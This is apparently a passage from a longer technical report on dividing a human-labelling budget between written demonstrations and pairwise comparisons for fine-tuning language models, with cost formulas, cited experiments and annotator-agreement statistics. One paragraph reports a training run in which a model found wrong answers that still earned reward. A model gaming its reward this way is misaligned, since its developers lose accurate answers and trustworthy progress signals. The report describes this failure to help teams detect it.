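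They also weaken the case for comparisons. The same paper gives a different learning method that does almost as well as the writer using only demonstrations. The number of demonstrations it needs depends on how many rules for correctness are possible, not on how many writers are possible. SFT therefore failed to extract information that the demonstrations contained. Some of the advantage that Wu and colleagues found for comparisons may come from this weakness of SFT, and better training on demonstrations could reduce it.

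### The writer's skill

A model trained to imitate written responses can at best match the people who wrote them. Training on comparisons can make it better than those writers, because an annotator can recognise a good summary that she could not have written. *Foundations of Large Language Models* adds that reinforcement learning lets a model explore and find good responses that aren't in the labelled data.

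This is true in general but probably does not explain the result with the novels. When Wu and colleagues had people rate summaries of whole books, even the 175-billion-parameter models scored well below the human writers. A 6-billion-parameter model presumably also summarized single passages less well than the human writers, so it could still learn a lot by imitating them. The limit did matter in the earlier study with Reddit posts, where reinforcement learning produced better summaries than the human ones. It should matter more now, because a model may already write better than the person a developer hires to teach it.

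### How a reward model helps without adding information

A reward model allows each human comparison to be reused many times. Wu and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for up to 200,000 attempts across the whole project. With 10,000 comparisons, that would be 20 scored attempts per comparison. But the reward model's information about people's preferences comes only from their choices and from what the language model had already learned, so its scores add no new information.

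*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in an ideal case, fitting a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning gives the same result as training on the comparisons directly. In this case, the reward model and the language model can represent exactly the same reward functions, and training finds the best solution each time.

Their experiments came out differently. They trained two versions of a model from Pythia, a family of open language models, to summarise Reddit posts. One version learned directly from human comparisons through DPO. For the other, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons, had the language model write 25 summaries per post, and used the summaries with the highest and lowest scores as a new pair for DPO. Both versions started from the same model, but the one with the reward model won clearly when GPT-4o judged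 the summaries. The gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points when the researchers used less human data.

They considered several explanations and found evidence that most of them couldn't fully explain the gain. If extra samples simply made training easier, adding more should have helped further, but nearly tripling the training set with new prompts made almost no difference. The gain also persisted when GPT-4o replaced the annotators and all the human-style choices concerned the starting model's own summaries, so judging a model's own responses can't be the only source of the advantage.

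The explanation that they found least evidence against goes as follows.

1. On many tasks it is simpler to check a response than to produce one. A person can see that a summary leaves out a death without being able to write well.
2. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the network is large enough for both.
3. A given set of comparisons therefore trains a good checker sooner than it trains a good writer.
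4. Reinforcement learning then looks for a writer who satisfies the checker. This leaves a much smaller set of possibilities than all the writers that the network could represent.

The information in the data stays the same, but learning to check responses takes less of it than learning to write them. This argument depends on checking being easier than writing, and on reinforcement learning being able to use the learned checker to train a writer with little loss. With unlimited data the advantage should disappear, because the comparisons would then be enough to determine the writer completely.

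Swamy and colleagues tested the argument by removing the difference in difficulty between writing and checking. For two-word summaries, writing is barely harder than checking, and the reward model improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point. They also replaced human preference with ROUGE-L, which measures a summary's overlap with a reference summary. Checking then requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it. With this score, the reward model gave no improvement, although further direct training still gave a small one. In the ordinary task, a reward model much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries about as well as one the same size as the language model, which suggests that checking summaries is simpler than writing them.

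These are good tests because the theory could easily have failed them, but they cover two ways of using comparisons, and neither version learned from extra demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues argue that the same reasoning applies to SFT, which also tries to learn the writer directly. If they are right, the advantage comes from first learning a rule for quality, which Joshi and colleagues show can also be learned from demonstrations. Comparisons may work better in practice mainly because the standard method for using them includes this step and SFT does not.

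The reward that DPO builds into a language model usually ranks new responses less accurately than a separate reward model does. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, argue that this is not because the language model must also learn to write the responses. They trained small models to recognise a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start, which is easy to check and hard to find. The DPO-style model was right 99.3% of the time on new examples, against 98.0% for the separate reward model, even though it could not produce a single correct route.

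They attribute the difference in ordinary use to wording. The DPO-style reward depends more on the particular tokens in a response, so it performs worse on paraphrased or translated responses. When the subject changed from general conversation to mathematics or code, it did as well as the separate model or better. This doesn't contradict the first step of Swamy and colleagues' argument, but it gives another reason why a separate reward model might learn more from the same comparisons. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) construct a case in which only a few features matter to the reward and a separate reward model needs far fewer comparisons than DPO. They also show that either method can perform better, depending on which of the two models can't represent the truth.

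### Equal numbers of answers and marks

The theory closest to Wu and colleagues' experiment is in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025), which compares learning from $n$ expert solutions with learning from $n$ judgements of the model's own attempts. Each problem has a right answer, and a judge marks each attempt as correct or not. The model may use up to $H$ tokens and scores higher the sooner it reaches the answer. In the worst case, any method that only imitates the expert solutions falls short of the best score by at least an amount proportional to $H/\sqrt{n}$. A simple method that uses the marks falls short by at most an amount proportional to $H/n$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Four times as much data therefore halves the first bound and quarters the second.

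The result requires that the starting model's attempts at the same problem vary in quality, and that the model have a reasonable chance of doing better than its own average. It does not assume that checking is easier to learn than writing. Variety makes imitation harder, because the model has to match solutions of many lengths and styles, but it helps a model that learns from marks, because some of its attempts are then worth repeating. Setlur and colleagues found both properties in common language models, and their tests on mathematics problems with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory.

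The expert in this theory may be weaker than a good human writer. Setlur and colleagues consider only experts whose solutions are fairly close to what the model could already produce, because training on very unfamiliar text causes problems. These solutions are correct but don't always take the shortest route. The method of Joshi and colleagues also learns at the slower rate when its demonstrations are imperfect, and at the faster rate only when they are always as good as possible. An hour of judging should therefore have the largest advantage over an hour of writing when the quality of the writing is uneven.

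Two wrong attempts get the same mark when each is graded only as correct or incorrect, but an annotator comparing them still has to prefer one. Her preference can be useful if one attempt is nearly right, but misleading if she chooses based on style.

### Where an hour of writing teaches more

If a model never produces a good answer, judges can only choose between bad ones. The model that recognised correct routes but never found one is an extreme case, since reinforcement learning would have had no correct route to reward. A few demonstrations could give the model correct routes to learn from.

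Writing is also the better use of an hour when the aim is to teach a format, a tone or a fixed procedure. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, calls imitation faster, cheaper and much more stable for these purposes. It also recommends imitation when the demonstrations are better than anything the model would produce on its own.

The same guide reports a run in which the reward stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, because the model had found wrong answers that still earned reward. A reward model trained on hasty comparisons can lead to the same failure, and more hours of the same judging could then make the model worse. To detect this, a team has to set aside some of its 2,000 hours to check the trained model's answers against a standard independent of the reward model.

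## Splitting a fixed budget and choosing a training method

The experiment with novels covered only four datasets, all for one task. Raghavendra and colleagues used more than 1,000 training runs to test how the result changes as money moves between writing and judging, and whether small and large budgets call for different splits.

### Five splits on four tasks

The researchers started from base models, which have been trained only to predict text. All had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and most runs used the open models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, each either a demonstration or a comparison. At each budget, they tested mixes in which demonstrations made up 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the examples. They trained each model on the demonstrations by SFT and then on the comparisons by DPO.

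| Task | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Reddit users' summaries of posts | People's choices between summaries | Wins against a reference summary, judged by GPT-4o |
| Helpfulness | The highest-rated existing response to each prompt | The highest-rated response against the lowest-rated | Wins against a reference response, judged by GPT-4o |
| Instruction following | Tülu 3, an open dataset | Tülu 3 | Accuracy on IFEval, a test with checkable instructions |
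| School mathematics | GPT-4o's solutions, if the final answer was right | Solutions by a small model, scored by GPT-4o | Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of word problems |

With fewer than about 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. As the budget grew, the best mixtures contained a larger share of comparisons, often three for every demonstration. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples of which 25% were demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 of which 75% were. In mathematics, even the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone.

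The researchers repeated some of the runs with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) instead of DPO. KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad, rather than from pairs. The results followed a similar pattern, so the advantage of comparisons isn't limited to DPO.

The data are less suited to a question about paid labour. The helpfulness demonstrations were existing responses with the best ratings, so the same ratings supplied both kinds of data. The summaries again came from Reddit users rather than trained annotators. For mathematics, GPT-4o wrote the demonstrations and scored the solutions used in the comparisons. The experiments therefore show how models respond to different mixtures of data, but not how much a person can teach a model in an hour.

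### The cold start

The pattern did not hold for models trained on comparisons alone. Small models hardly improved. Larger ones eventually got better at summarising and following instructions, but only modestly better at mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem.

They explain this by the form of the answers. In the mathematics data, a good solution had numbered steps followed by a final number, while the base model often answered without showing any working. One problem asks for the price of a pair of boots that costs $5 more than two pairs of heels together. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The base model answered $200 and showed no working.

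DPO penalizes a model for moving away from its reference model. If the reference seldom shows its working, the trained model has to move far from it to produce step-by-step solutions, so this habit is hard to change. Lowering $\beta$, which weakens the penalty, slightly improved the results in mathematics, which is consistent with this explanation.

Replacing 1,000 of the 10,000 examples with demonstrations largely solved the problem, bringing the answers into the right format and greatly improving accuracy. The researchers also tried 100 demonstrations. They report gains of 15% to 20% on tests such as GSM8K when demonstrations made up less than 10% of the examples, although the version they examined most closely had exactly 10%.

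The boots problem shows what each stage contributed. After 10,000 comparisons and no demonstrations, the model wrote eight numbered lines, the last five of them identical, and never reached an answer. After 1,000 demonstrations alone, it set out its steps correctly but subtracted the five dollars instead of adding them. After both the 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 comparisons, it got the right answer. The researchers picked this one example, but the answer lengths in a sample of 50 are consistent with it. Answers averaged 568 characters after comparisons alone and 446 after both stages, which is close to the training solutions' average of 457.

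Even the run without demonstrations benefited indirectly from them. The solutions in the mathematics comparisons came from a Llama model that the researchers had already trained on 1,000 demonstrations, because a base model's attempts would have been too poor. A team starting with only a base model would also have to pay for those demonstrations, or collect comparisons between much worse answers.

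### When demonstrations cost more

A budget counted in examples treats a demonstration and a comparison as equally expensive. If demonstrations make up a share $s$ of the examples and the cost ratio is $\rho$, their share of the money is

$$m=\frac{s\rho}{s\rho+(1-s)}$$

If a demonstration costs 3.2 times as much as a comparison, the ratio from the Reddit timings, a team that makes 25% of its examples demonstrations spends 52% of its money on them. If it instead spent 25% of its money on demonstrations, it would get about one demonstration for every ten comparisons.

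Raghavendra and colleagues tested cost ratios of 10:1, 5:1, 2:1, 1:1 and 1:5 between demonstrations and comparisons, for mathematics and instruction following, using Llama 3.1 8B. They simulated these ratios by rescaling their plots to show what each mixture would have cost. At most ratios, it was better to buy some demonstrations first and then spend more on comparisons. SFT alone was better only for small budgets, or when a demonstration cost much less than a comparison.

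The next table shows why. It applies their main findings at different prices, using the mixture with 25% demonstrations.

| Cost ratio | Share of money spent on demonstrations | Mixed examples for the price of 1,000 demonstrations | Cost of the 20,000 examples relative to the 5,000 that matched them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 77% | 3,080 | 9.5 times |
| 5:1 | 63% | 2,500 | 8 times |
| 3.2:1 | 52% | 2,060 | 6.8 times |
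| 2:1 | 40% | 1,600 | 5.6 times |
| 1:1 | 25% | 1,000 | 4 times |
| 1:5 | 6% | 250 | 2 times |

At 5:1, a team can trade 1,000 demonstrations for 2,500 mixed examples, which is beyond the range where SFT alone did best. At 1:5, the same trade yields only 250 mixed examples, well inside that range. The last column also shows that the main result is robust, since the 5,000 examples would cost half as much as the 20,000 even if a comparison cost five times as much as a demonstration.

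### The prices behind the ratios

For synthetic mathematics data, Raghavendra and colleagues paid GPT-4o fees of $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per comparison, a ratio of about 2:1. For human work, they cite published prices of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison, and state that the ratio is between 1:1 and 2:1. However, those prices give a range of 0.75:1 to 1.5:1, and at the lower end a demonstration would be cheaper than a comparison.

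The prices in this calculation are less reliable than the arithmetic. The price of a demonstration comes from *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), which describes a platform where people write examples that a model will misclassify but another person will not. Such an example may be a single sentence, and writing one is a different task from answering a prompt well. Elsewhere, Raghavendra and colleagues use the same $0.50 to $1.00 as the price of annotating an example in general. In their 2024 paper on AI feedback, Lee and colleagues estimated the $0.67 from a price list rather than from actual spending.

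The ratio of writing time to judging time can be low when both tasks are very short. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) gives minimum times for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Writing a new example takes at least a minute and labelling an existing one takes at least 45 seconds, a ratio of about 1.3:1. Writing a summary takes several times as long as writing an inference example, but choosing between two summaries takes only a little longer than labelling one.

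None of this invalidates the test of cost ratios, because the simulated range is wide enough to include the stated ratios, the corrected ones, and the measured ratio of 3.2. It is risky, though, to assume that 1:1 or 2:1 is the normal cost ratio for human work and plan a budget around it without a timing pilot.

### How exact the split has to be

Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, extended the experiment to newer models of up to 14 billion parameters. They looked for every split that came close to the best result, not just the best split. With a tolerance of 5%, for example, a split that scores 57% counts as near-optimal if the best one scores 60%.

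With a 10% tolerance, the near-optimal range covered 55% to 75% of possible splits on most tasks for models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The range was generally wider for larger models and when demonstrations cost more. In the tests that varied the cost ratio from 1:1 to 10:1, the researchers left out runs without demonstrations because those consistently did worse.

This can be consistent with the finding that 5,000 well-divided examples can match 20,000 badly divided ones, if accuracy improves only slowly with more data. In an invented example, accuracy is around 60% and rises by one percentage point each time the data doubles. Going from 5,000 to 20,000 examples then adds two points, so a better split that adds two points achieves the same accuracy with a quarter of the data. But two points is only about 3% of the score, so Wang and colleagues would count both splits as near-optimal.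 Whether the split matters depends on how much a team would pay for those two points.

Some of the apparent flexibility may come from the measurements. Wang and colleagues scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which may miss improvements that a reader would notice. On helpfulness, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored about 2.0 before training and 2.3 after, and the researchers note that when no split improves a model much, every split looks close to the best. They add that a fixed percentage allows a larger absolute gap when the best score is higher, which explains at least part of the widening in larger models.

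Below 5,000 examples their curves were noisy and sometimes fell as the data grew, so they left those budgets out of the main analysis. The threshold of 1,000 examples for SFT alone falls in this range, so it is best treated as a rough guide.

They found similar patterns when they replaced DPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training favours those that score above the rest of the group. The scores came from automatic checks or existing reward models, so the test didn't show how many human comparisons a team should buy to train its own reward model.

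To choose a split, they recommend training a small model from the same family on five splits, ranging from no demonstrations to only demonstrations, and using the middle of the small model's near-optimal range for the larger model. Splits chosen this way were near-optimal for the larger model in 94.3% of cases with a 5% tolerance and 97.1% with a 10% tolerance. These rates are less impressive than they look, because even a random split would have succeeded more than half the time on most tasks with a 10% tolerance.

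A practical obstacle is that testing all five splits at the full budget of $B$ examples requires $B$ demonstrations for one extreme and $B$ comparisons for the other, twice as many examples as the team planned to buy. The procedure saves computing time, but the researchers estimate that computing costs 3 to 5 orders of magnitude less than human annotation, so the procedure suits people who already have the data. A team buying labels could run the test with 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons, which would cost about $10,700 at the speeds for Reddit posts, and then use all of them in the final training.

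### What developers bought

The large developers bought far more comparisons than a 25% share of demonstrations implies. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used 12,725 training examples for SFT and had contractors rank four to nine answers to each of 33,207 prompts. Those rankings amount to between 199,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Another 31,144 prompts for reinforcement learning needed no human labels.

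Of the prompts for SFT, 11,295 came from the contractors and only 1,430 from customers. OpenAI needed contractors to write prompts at first because few people sent instructions to the ordinary GPT-3. There were fewer separately written demonstrations than the total of 12,725 prompts, because the researchers built several examples from the same instruction by combining its sample questions and answers in different ways. Once an early model could follow instructions, customers supplied most of the prompts for the rankings. OpenAI's labellers preferred the SFT models to GPT-3 and the final models to the SFT models. But Ouyang and colleagues built only one dataset of demonstrations and one of rankings, so their results don't show whether a different split would have worked better.

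Meta explained its split more explicitly in *Llama 2* (2023), its paper on a family of open chat models. It began with public instruction data but found much of it too uniform or too poor, so it set aside millions of examples and used a smaller number from its own vendors. It stopped at 27,540 demonstrations. Its researchers had compared 180 handwritten responses with the fine-tuned model's and found the model's "often competitive". They concluded that they could move annotation effort from writing to judging.

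Meta then collected 1,418,091 comparisons, or 51 for every demonstration. If its cost ratio had been 3.2, demonstrations would have accounted for about 6% of the labour. Its reward models were still becoming more accurate with more data when the paper appeared.

| Model | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Comparisons per demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 12,725 | 199,000 to 1.2 million, from 33,207 rankings | 16 to 94 |
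| Llama 2 (2023) | 27,540 | 1.4 million | 51 |

These proportions are a poor guide for a smaller team. Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches to keep its reward model accurate as the chat model changed, so many of the 1.4 million comparisons were for versions of the chat model that it had since replaced. Meta was also training general assistants, which handle far more kinds of request than a model that only summarises posts.

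OpenAI and Meta made opposite choices about reading time. OpenAI collected rankings, while Meta asked for a single choice per prompt so that it could cover more varied prompts. Meta's annotators also wrote the prompts themselves. Raghavendra and colleagues leave out this cost because they assume the prompts already exist. If writing a prompt takes a minute, then at $30 an hour it adds 50 cents to the cost of both a demonstration and a comparison, and the cost ratio for Reddit posts falls from 3.2 to 2.1.

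Such work can cost much more than the running example assumes. Interconnects' *llama 2 from meta* estimated that Meta's preference data would have cost about $25 million at market rates. That comes to nearly $18 per comparison, against 51 cents for the Reddit posts. This is an outsider's estimate, but Meta's annotators also wrote prompts and held conversations of about four turns. At $18 each, the whole $60,000 would buy about 3,300 comparisons.

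For its next generation of models, Meta did both kinds of work in every round of training instead of in separate stages. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with new comparisons and new SFT data, including responses written by Meta's latest models. After choosing the better response, annotators could also edit it. An edited answer is close to a demonstration, and it gives a ranking of three responses after one reading of the prompt. Meta trained its reward model on all the comparisons collected so far but used only the latest batches for DPO, so older judgements stayed useful for longer in the reward model.

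Comparable human data counts for 2025 and 2026 are scarce. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected them. The largest recent human preference datasets released for models are from NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. Lambert puts a smaller contract for comparisons at about $500,000, delivered over about six weeks. Teams can expect to discard more data from early batches than from later ones because of quality problems, and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. The team with $60,000 has about an eighth of the money in such a contract, so it has little to spend on replacing a failed first batch.

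### From costs to a method

The next table gives a starting point for choosing a method. The size of the budget is the number of examples it would buy if a quarter of them were demonstrations:

$$n=\frac{B}{0.25\,C_D+0.75\,C_C}$$

where $B$ is the money available for training data, and $C_D$ and $C_C$ are the costs of one demonstration and one comparison.

| Starting model | Budget in mixed examples | Cost ratio | Method |
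|---|---|---|---|
| Often wrong, or answers in the wrong form | Under 1,000 | Any | SFT only |
| Often wrong, or answers in the wrong form | Over 1,000 | Well below 1 | SFT only, until the model matches the writers |
| Often wrong, or answers in the wrong form | 1,000 to 10,000 | About 1 or higher | SFT on 10% to 25% of the examples, then DPO |
| Often wrong, or answers in the wrong form | Over 10,000 | About 1 or higher | A little SFT, then DPO in rounds or a reward model with reinforcement learning |
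| Already writes as well as the people available | Under 10,000 | Any | DPO, without new demonstrations |
| Already writes as well as the people available | Over 10,000 | Any | A reward model with reinforcement learning, or DPO in rounds |

The experiments with base models most directly support the first and third rows, while the second depends on simulated prices. The boundary at 10,000 is a matter of judgement, because no study has varied the split while training a reward model on human comparisons. In the work on novels, 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a useful reward model, but a small gain may not justify the extra work of reinforcement learning.

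The last two rows matter more now than they did in 2022. Many open models have already been through SFT, so someone else has paid for the demonstrations needed to avoid a cold start. Such a model may still need a few hundred new demonstrations if the task requires an unfamiliar format. Otherwise, training it to imitate weaker writers could make it worse, however cheap their work is.

The cost ratio between writing and judging affects the choice of training method less than one might expect. Between 1:1 and 10:1, it mostly changes how many comparisons a team can afford after collecting the first demonstrations. A team can skip those demonstrations if the model is already good enough, but otherwise a small budget may leave nothing for comparisons.

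A team with a reward model can also use rejection sampling, which is simpler than full reinforcement learning. The language model writes several responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the team uses SFT to train the language model on the highest-scoring one. Meta used only rejection sampling for the first four versions of *Llama 2* trained on human preferences, then added reinforcement learning. If a computer can check the answers, as in much of mathematics, the team can use those checks as the reward and may not need any human comparisons.

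### Dividing the $60,000

Suppose the team wants to train an open base model to summarise Reddit posts. At $1.63 per demonstration and 51 cents per comparison, $60,000 would buy about 75,800 mixed examples, nearly four times the largest budget that Raghavendra and colleagues tested. The fourth row of the table applies. But the team doesn't have to spend the whole budget, and it would do better to buy in stages.

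| Step | Items | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing pilot | 200 demonstrations, 200 comparisons | 14 | $430 |
| First demonstrations | 1,200 | 65 | $1,960 |
| Blind check of the model against the writers | 200 comparisons | 3 | $100 |
| More demonstrations, if the model loses | 2,000 | 109 | $3,260 |
| First round of comparisons | 10,000 | 171 | $5,130 |
| Second round, with the improved model | 10,000 | 171 | $5,130 |
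| Total | | 533 | $16,000 |

The team trains on 1,000 of the first 1,200 demonstrations and keeps the other 200 for a test like Meta's. The model summarises the same 200 posts, and annotators choose between its summary and the human one without knowing which is which. If the two are equally good, the model should win about half the time, give or take about 7 percentage points. A model that wins only 30% of the time can still learn from the writers. At 50% or above, more demonstrations of the same quality would probably add little, and the team can save the $3,260.

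If the team buys every item in the plan, it trains on 3,000 demonstrations and 20,000 comparisons, not counting the pilot. Demonstrations are then 13% of these examples and 32% of their cost. The team can use DPO after the first round, then collect the second round on the improved model's summaries. It can decide later whether to train a reward model, because all 20,000 comparisons would still be available for that.

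A similar cost ratio can lead to a different method when the work is expensive. Suppose lawyers at $100 an hour need three hours for a demonstration and one hour for a comparison (these times are invented). The cost ratio is 3, almost the same as for the Reddit posts, but $60,000 buys only 400 mixed examples. The first row therefore applies, and the team should spend the money on up to 200 demonstrations unless the model already writes as well as the lawyers.

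For the Reddit posts, about $44,000 remains after the two rounds. The team could spend it on more comparisons or on second opinions for the 20,000 comparisons it already has, each of which records one person's choice.

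## What double-labelling for agreement checks adds to the bill

To estimate how often annotators would disagree on its 20,000 comparisons, the team can double-label some of them, which means asking a second annotator to judge the same pair without seeing the first choice. The agreement rate is the share of double-labelled pairs on which both annotators chose the same response. Second labels can also improve the training data.

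### The cost of a second judgement

Suppose a team has $N$ comparisons and one judgement costs $c$. The team double-labels a fraction $q$ of them, the overlap share. Every item needs a first judgement and $qN$ items need a second, so the judging costs $Nc(1+q)$. The two annotators disagree on a fraction $d$ of the double-labelled items. A third person, usually a senior one, then settles each disagreement at a cost of $a$, which is called adjudication. The total is

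$$T = N\,[\,c(1+q) + q\,d\,a\,]$$

A disagreement rate of 27% is realistic, since Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) measured 73% agreement among the people who compared answers in *WebGPT*, which trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. The next table uses the 27% rate, the Reddit price of 51 cents per comparison, and an adjudicator who costs twice as much. The cost ratio assumes that nobody checks the demonstrations.

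| Overlap share | Added to the bill | Extra cost for 10,000 comparisons | Cost per comparison | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $0 | $0.51 | 3.2 |
| 5% | 8% | $390 | $0.55 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 15% | $790 | $0.59 | 2.8 |
| 25% | 38% | $1,970 | $0.71 | 2.3 |
| 100% | 154% | $7,890 | $1.30 | 1.25 |

Double-labelling every comparison makes each one cost about 2.5 times as much, which removes most of the price advantage over demonstrations. The whole $60,000 would then buy 46,000 comparisons instead of 117,000.

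Adjudication adds more to the bill when specialists do it. If an adjudicator costs ten times as much as an annotator, a 10% overlap adds 37%. A team that only wants to know the agreement rate can leave disagreements unresolved and keep the first label, in which case the same overlap adds 10%.

Some projects ask more than two people. If $k$ people judge each overlapped item, the judgements alone cost

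$$N c\,[\,1+q(k-1)\,]$$

Even a small overlap share can be expensive when many people label the same items. For *Value Imprint* (2024), a study of the human values in a public preference dataset, five researchers all labelled the same 200 of 6,501 items. This 3% overlap added 12% to the number of labels. Nakano and colleagues judged around 100 comparisons themselves and asked their 56 contractors to judge the same ones. If they all did, this took about 5,500 more judgements than labelling each item once, equal to about a quarter of the 21,500 comparisons in the whole dataset. At about ten minutes each, the extra judgements would have taken over 900 hours.

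Other teams have several people label every item. In *HRLAIF* (2024), a Chinese study of AI feedback, three people judged every pair, which cost ¥2.1 per judgement and ¥6.3 per pair. Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, paid $4,078 for five labels on each of 10,500 items. Each label cost only about 8 cents, but the annotators were sorting texts and images into categories, which is probably quicker than comparing two responses.

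If annotators must pick a winner, three judgements always produce a majority. Asking for the third only when the first two disagree gives the same result, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. This takes 2.27 judgements per item on average instead of 3, and the cost falls in proportion if all three judgements cost the same.

### How many items to double-label

Teams often set the overlap as a percentage, but the precision of the agreement rate depends mainly on the number of double-labelled items. For a 95% margin of error of $m$ either way, the number needed is

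$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,A(1-A)}{m^2}$$

where $A$ is the agreement rate. *Annotating Ambiguous Images* (2023) rearranges the usual confidence interval in the same way to find how many people should label one image. With 73% agreement and a margin of 3 percentage points, $n$ is 841.

| Margin of error | Items | Extra cost, with adjudication | Share of 10,000 | Share of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 76 | $60 | 0.8% | 0.08% |
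| 5 points | 303 | $240 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 3 points | 841 | $660 | 8% | 0.8% |
| 2 points | 1,893 | $1,490 | 19% | 1.9% |
| 1 point | 7,572 | $5,980 | 76% | 8% |

If a team with 1,000 comparisons double-labelled a fixed 10% of them, its margin of error would be almost 9 points. A team with 100,000 would get a margin of less than one point but pay about $7,900, while a 3-point margin would cost $660. Dataset size affects the number of items needed only when the sample is a large part of the dataset. For 1,000 comparisons, the standard correction reduces the 841 items needed for a 3-point margin to about 460.

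Few researchers work out such numbers. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) reviewed 591 publications that introduced text datasets. When researchers inspected a sample for errors, the median sample was 200 items, and none of the publications gave a statistical reason for the size. The review recommends at least 500. That is suitable for measuring error rates, which are usually low, but at 73% agreement it leaves a margin of error of 4 points. Double-labelled samples can be even smaller. For *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 229,000 requests to coding agents, two people independently labelled 90 items per task before a model labelled the rest. They agreed on the purpose of 75.6% of the requests they both labelled, with a margin of error of about 9 points.

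A team needs many more double-labelled items if it wants a separate agreement rate for each topic. For ten topics, a margin of 3 points on each rate requires about 8,400 double-labelled items, costing $6,600. A margin of 10 points requires 760 items, costing $600. If the team oversamples rare topics, it has to weight the results by each topic's real share before calculating an overall rate.

Tracking annotators individually is somewhat cheaper, because each double-labelled item counts towards two people's records. Ten annotators with 76 shared items each need 380 items, or about $300. The resulting margin of 10 points is too wide to rank people with similar skills, but it is enough to find someone who clicks at random. That person would agree with colleagues about 50% of the time instead of 73%. Each annotator should share items with several colleagues, because a careful person paired only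 with a careless one would look careless too.

### Correcting for chance

Two people who choose at random agree on half of all comparisons, so 73% is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If both annotators choose the first response half the time, $P_e$ is 50%, so 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46.

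Labellers in *WebGPT* could also make a neutral choice by calling two answers equally good. If one labeller was neutral and the other preferred an answer, *WebGPT* counted half an agreement. Under that rule, chance agreement is $0.5 + t^2/2$, where $t$ is the share of neutral choices. If 20% of the choices were neutral (an assumed figure), chance agreement would be 52% and kappa 0.44.

Kappa is most useful for comparing tasks with different numbers of labels. Baumann and colleagues' 75.6% agreement gives a kappa of 0.71, because people choosing among seven categories rarely agree by chance. In *Best Practices for Machine Learning Systems* (2023), people scoring how engineering practices affect software quality gave identical scores almost as often, 73.56% of the time, but their kappa was 0.40.

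Kappa can also mislead. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, describes cases where kappa is low despite high observed agreement because one label is much more common than the others. For example, if the interface always puts an improved model's response second and both annotators choose it 95% of the time, chance agreement is 90.5%, so 93% agreement gives a kappa of 0.26. If the interface shuffles the order and the team records the choices as "first" or "second", the same judgements give a kappa of 0.86. Shuffling the order is worthwhile anyway, since some annotators favour one position.

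### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose every comparison has a right answer, each annotator finds it with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

With 73% agreement, $p$ is 84%. Accuracy is higher than agreement because a single mistake by either person is enough to cause a disagreement.

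The 84% accuracy estimate assumes all pairs are equally hard. If instead 46% of the pairs have an obvious winner and annotators guess on the other 54%, they still agree 73% of the time but are also right only 73% of the time. If two equally skilled annotators make independent mistakes and never do worse than guessing, 73% agreement is compatible with any accuracy from 73% to 84%.

Shared mistakes can make accuracy lower still. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists two common ones, preferring a longer answer and preferring a fluent answer that is wrong. Suppose both annotators choose the wrong answer on a fifth of the pairs and make independent mistakes on the rest. With 73% agreement overall, each would be right only about 63% of the time. James adds that tight deadlines can raise agreement by encouraging superficial judgements. For example, two hurried annotators will agree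 very often if both pick the longer answer.

Comparing labellers' judgements with an expert's can reveal some mistakes that the labellers share. In *WebGPT*, the researchers agreed with the labellers 74% of the time, about as often as the labellers agreed with one another. If the labellers had shared a habit that the researchers lacked, they would probably have agreed more with each other than with the researchers.

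The same figures also suggest that not every pair has a right answer. If labellers were 84% accurate and all mistakes were independent, 74% agreement would imply that the researchers were only about 85% accurate. The researchers wrote the instructions, so it seems unlikely that they got one comparison in seven wrong. More likely, many pairs had no clear winner.

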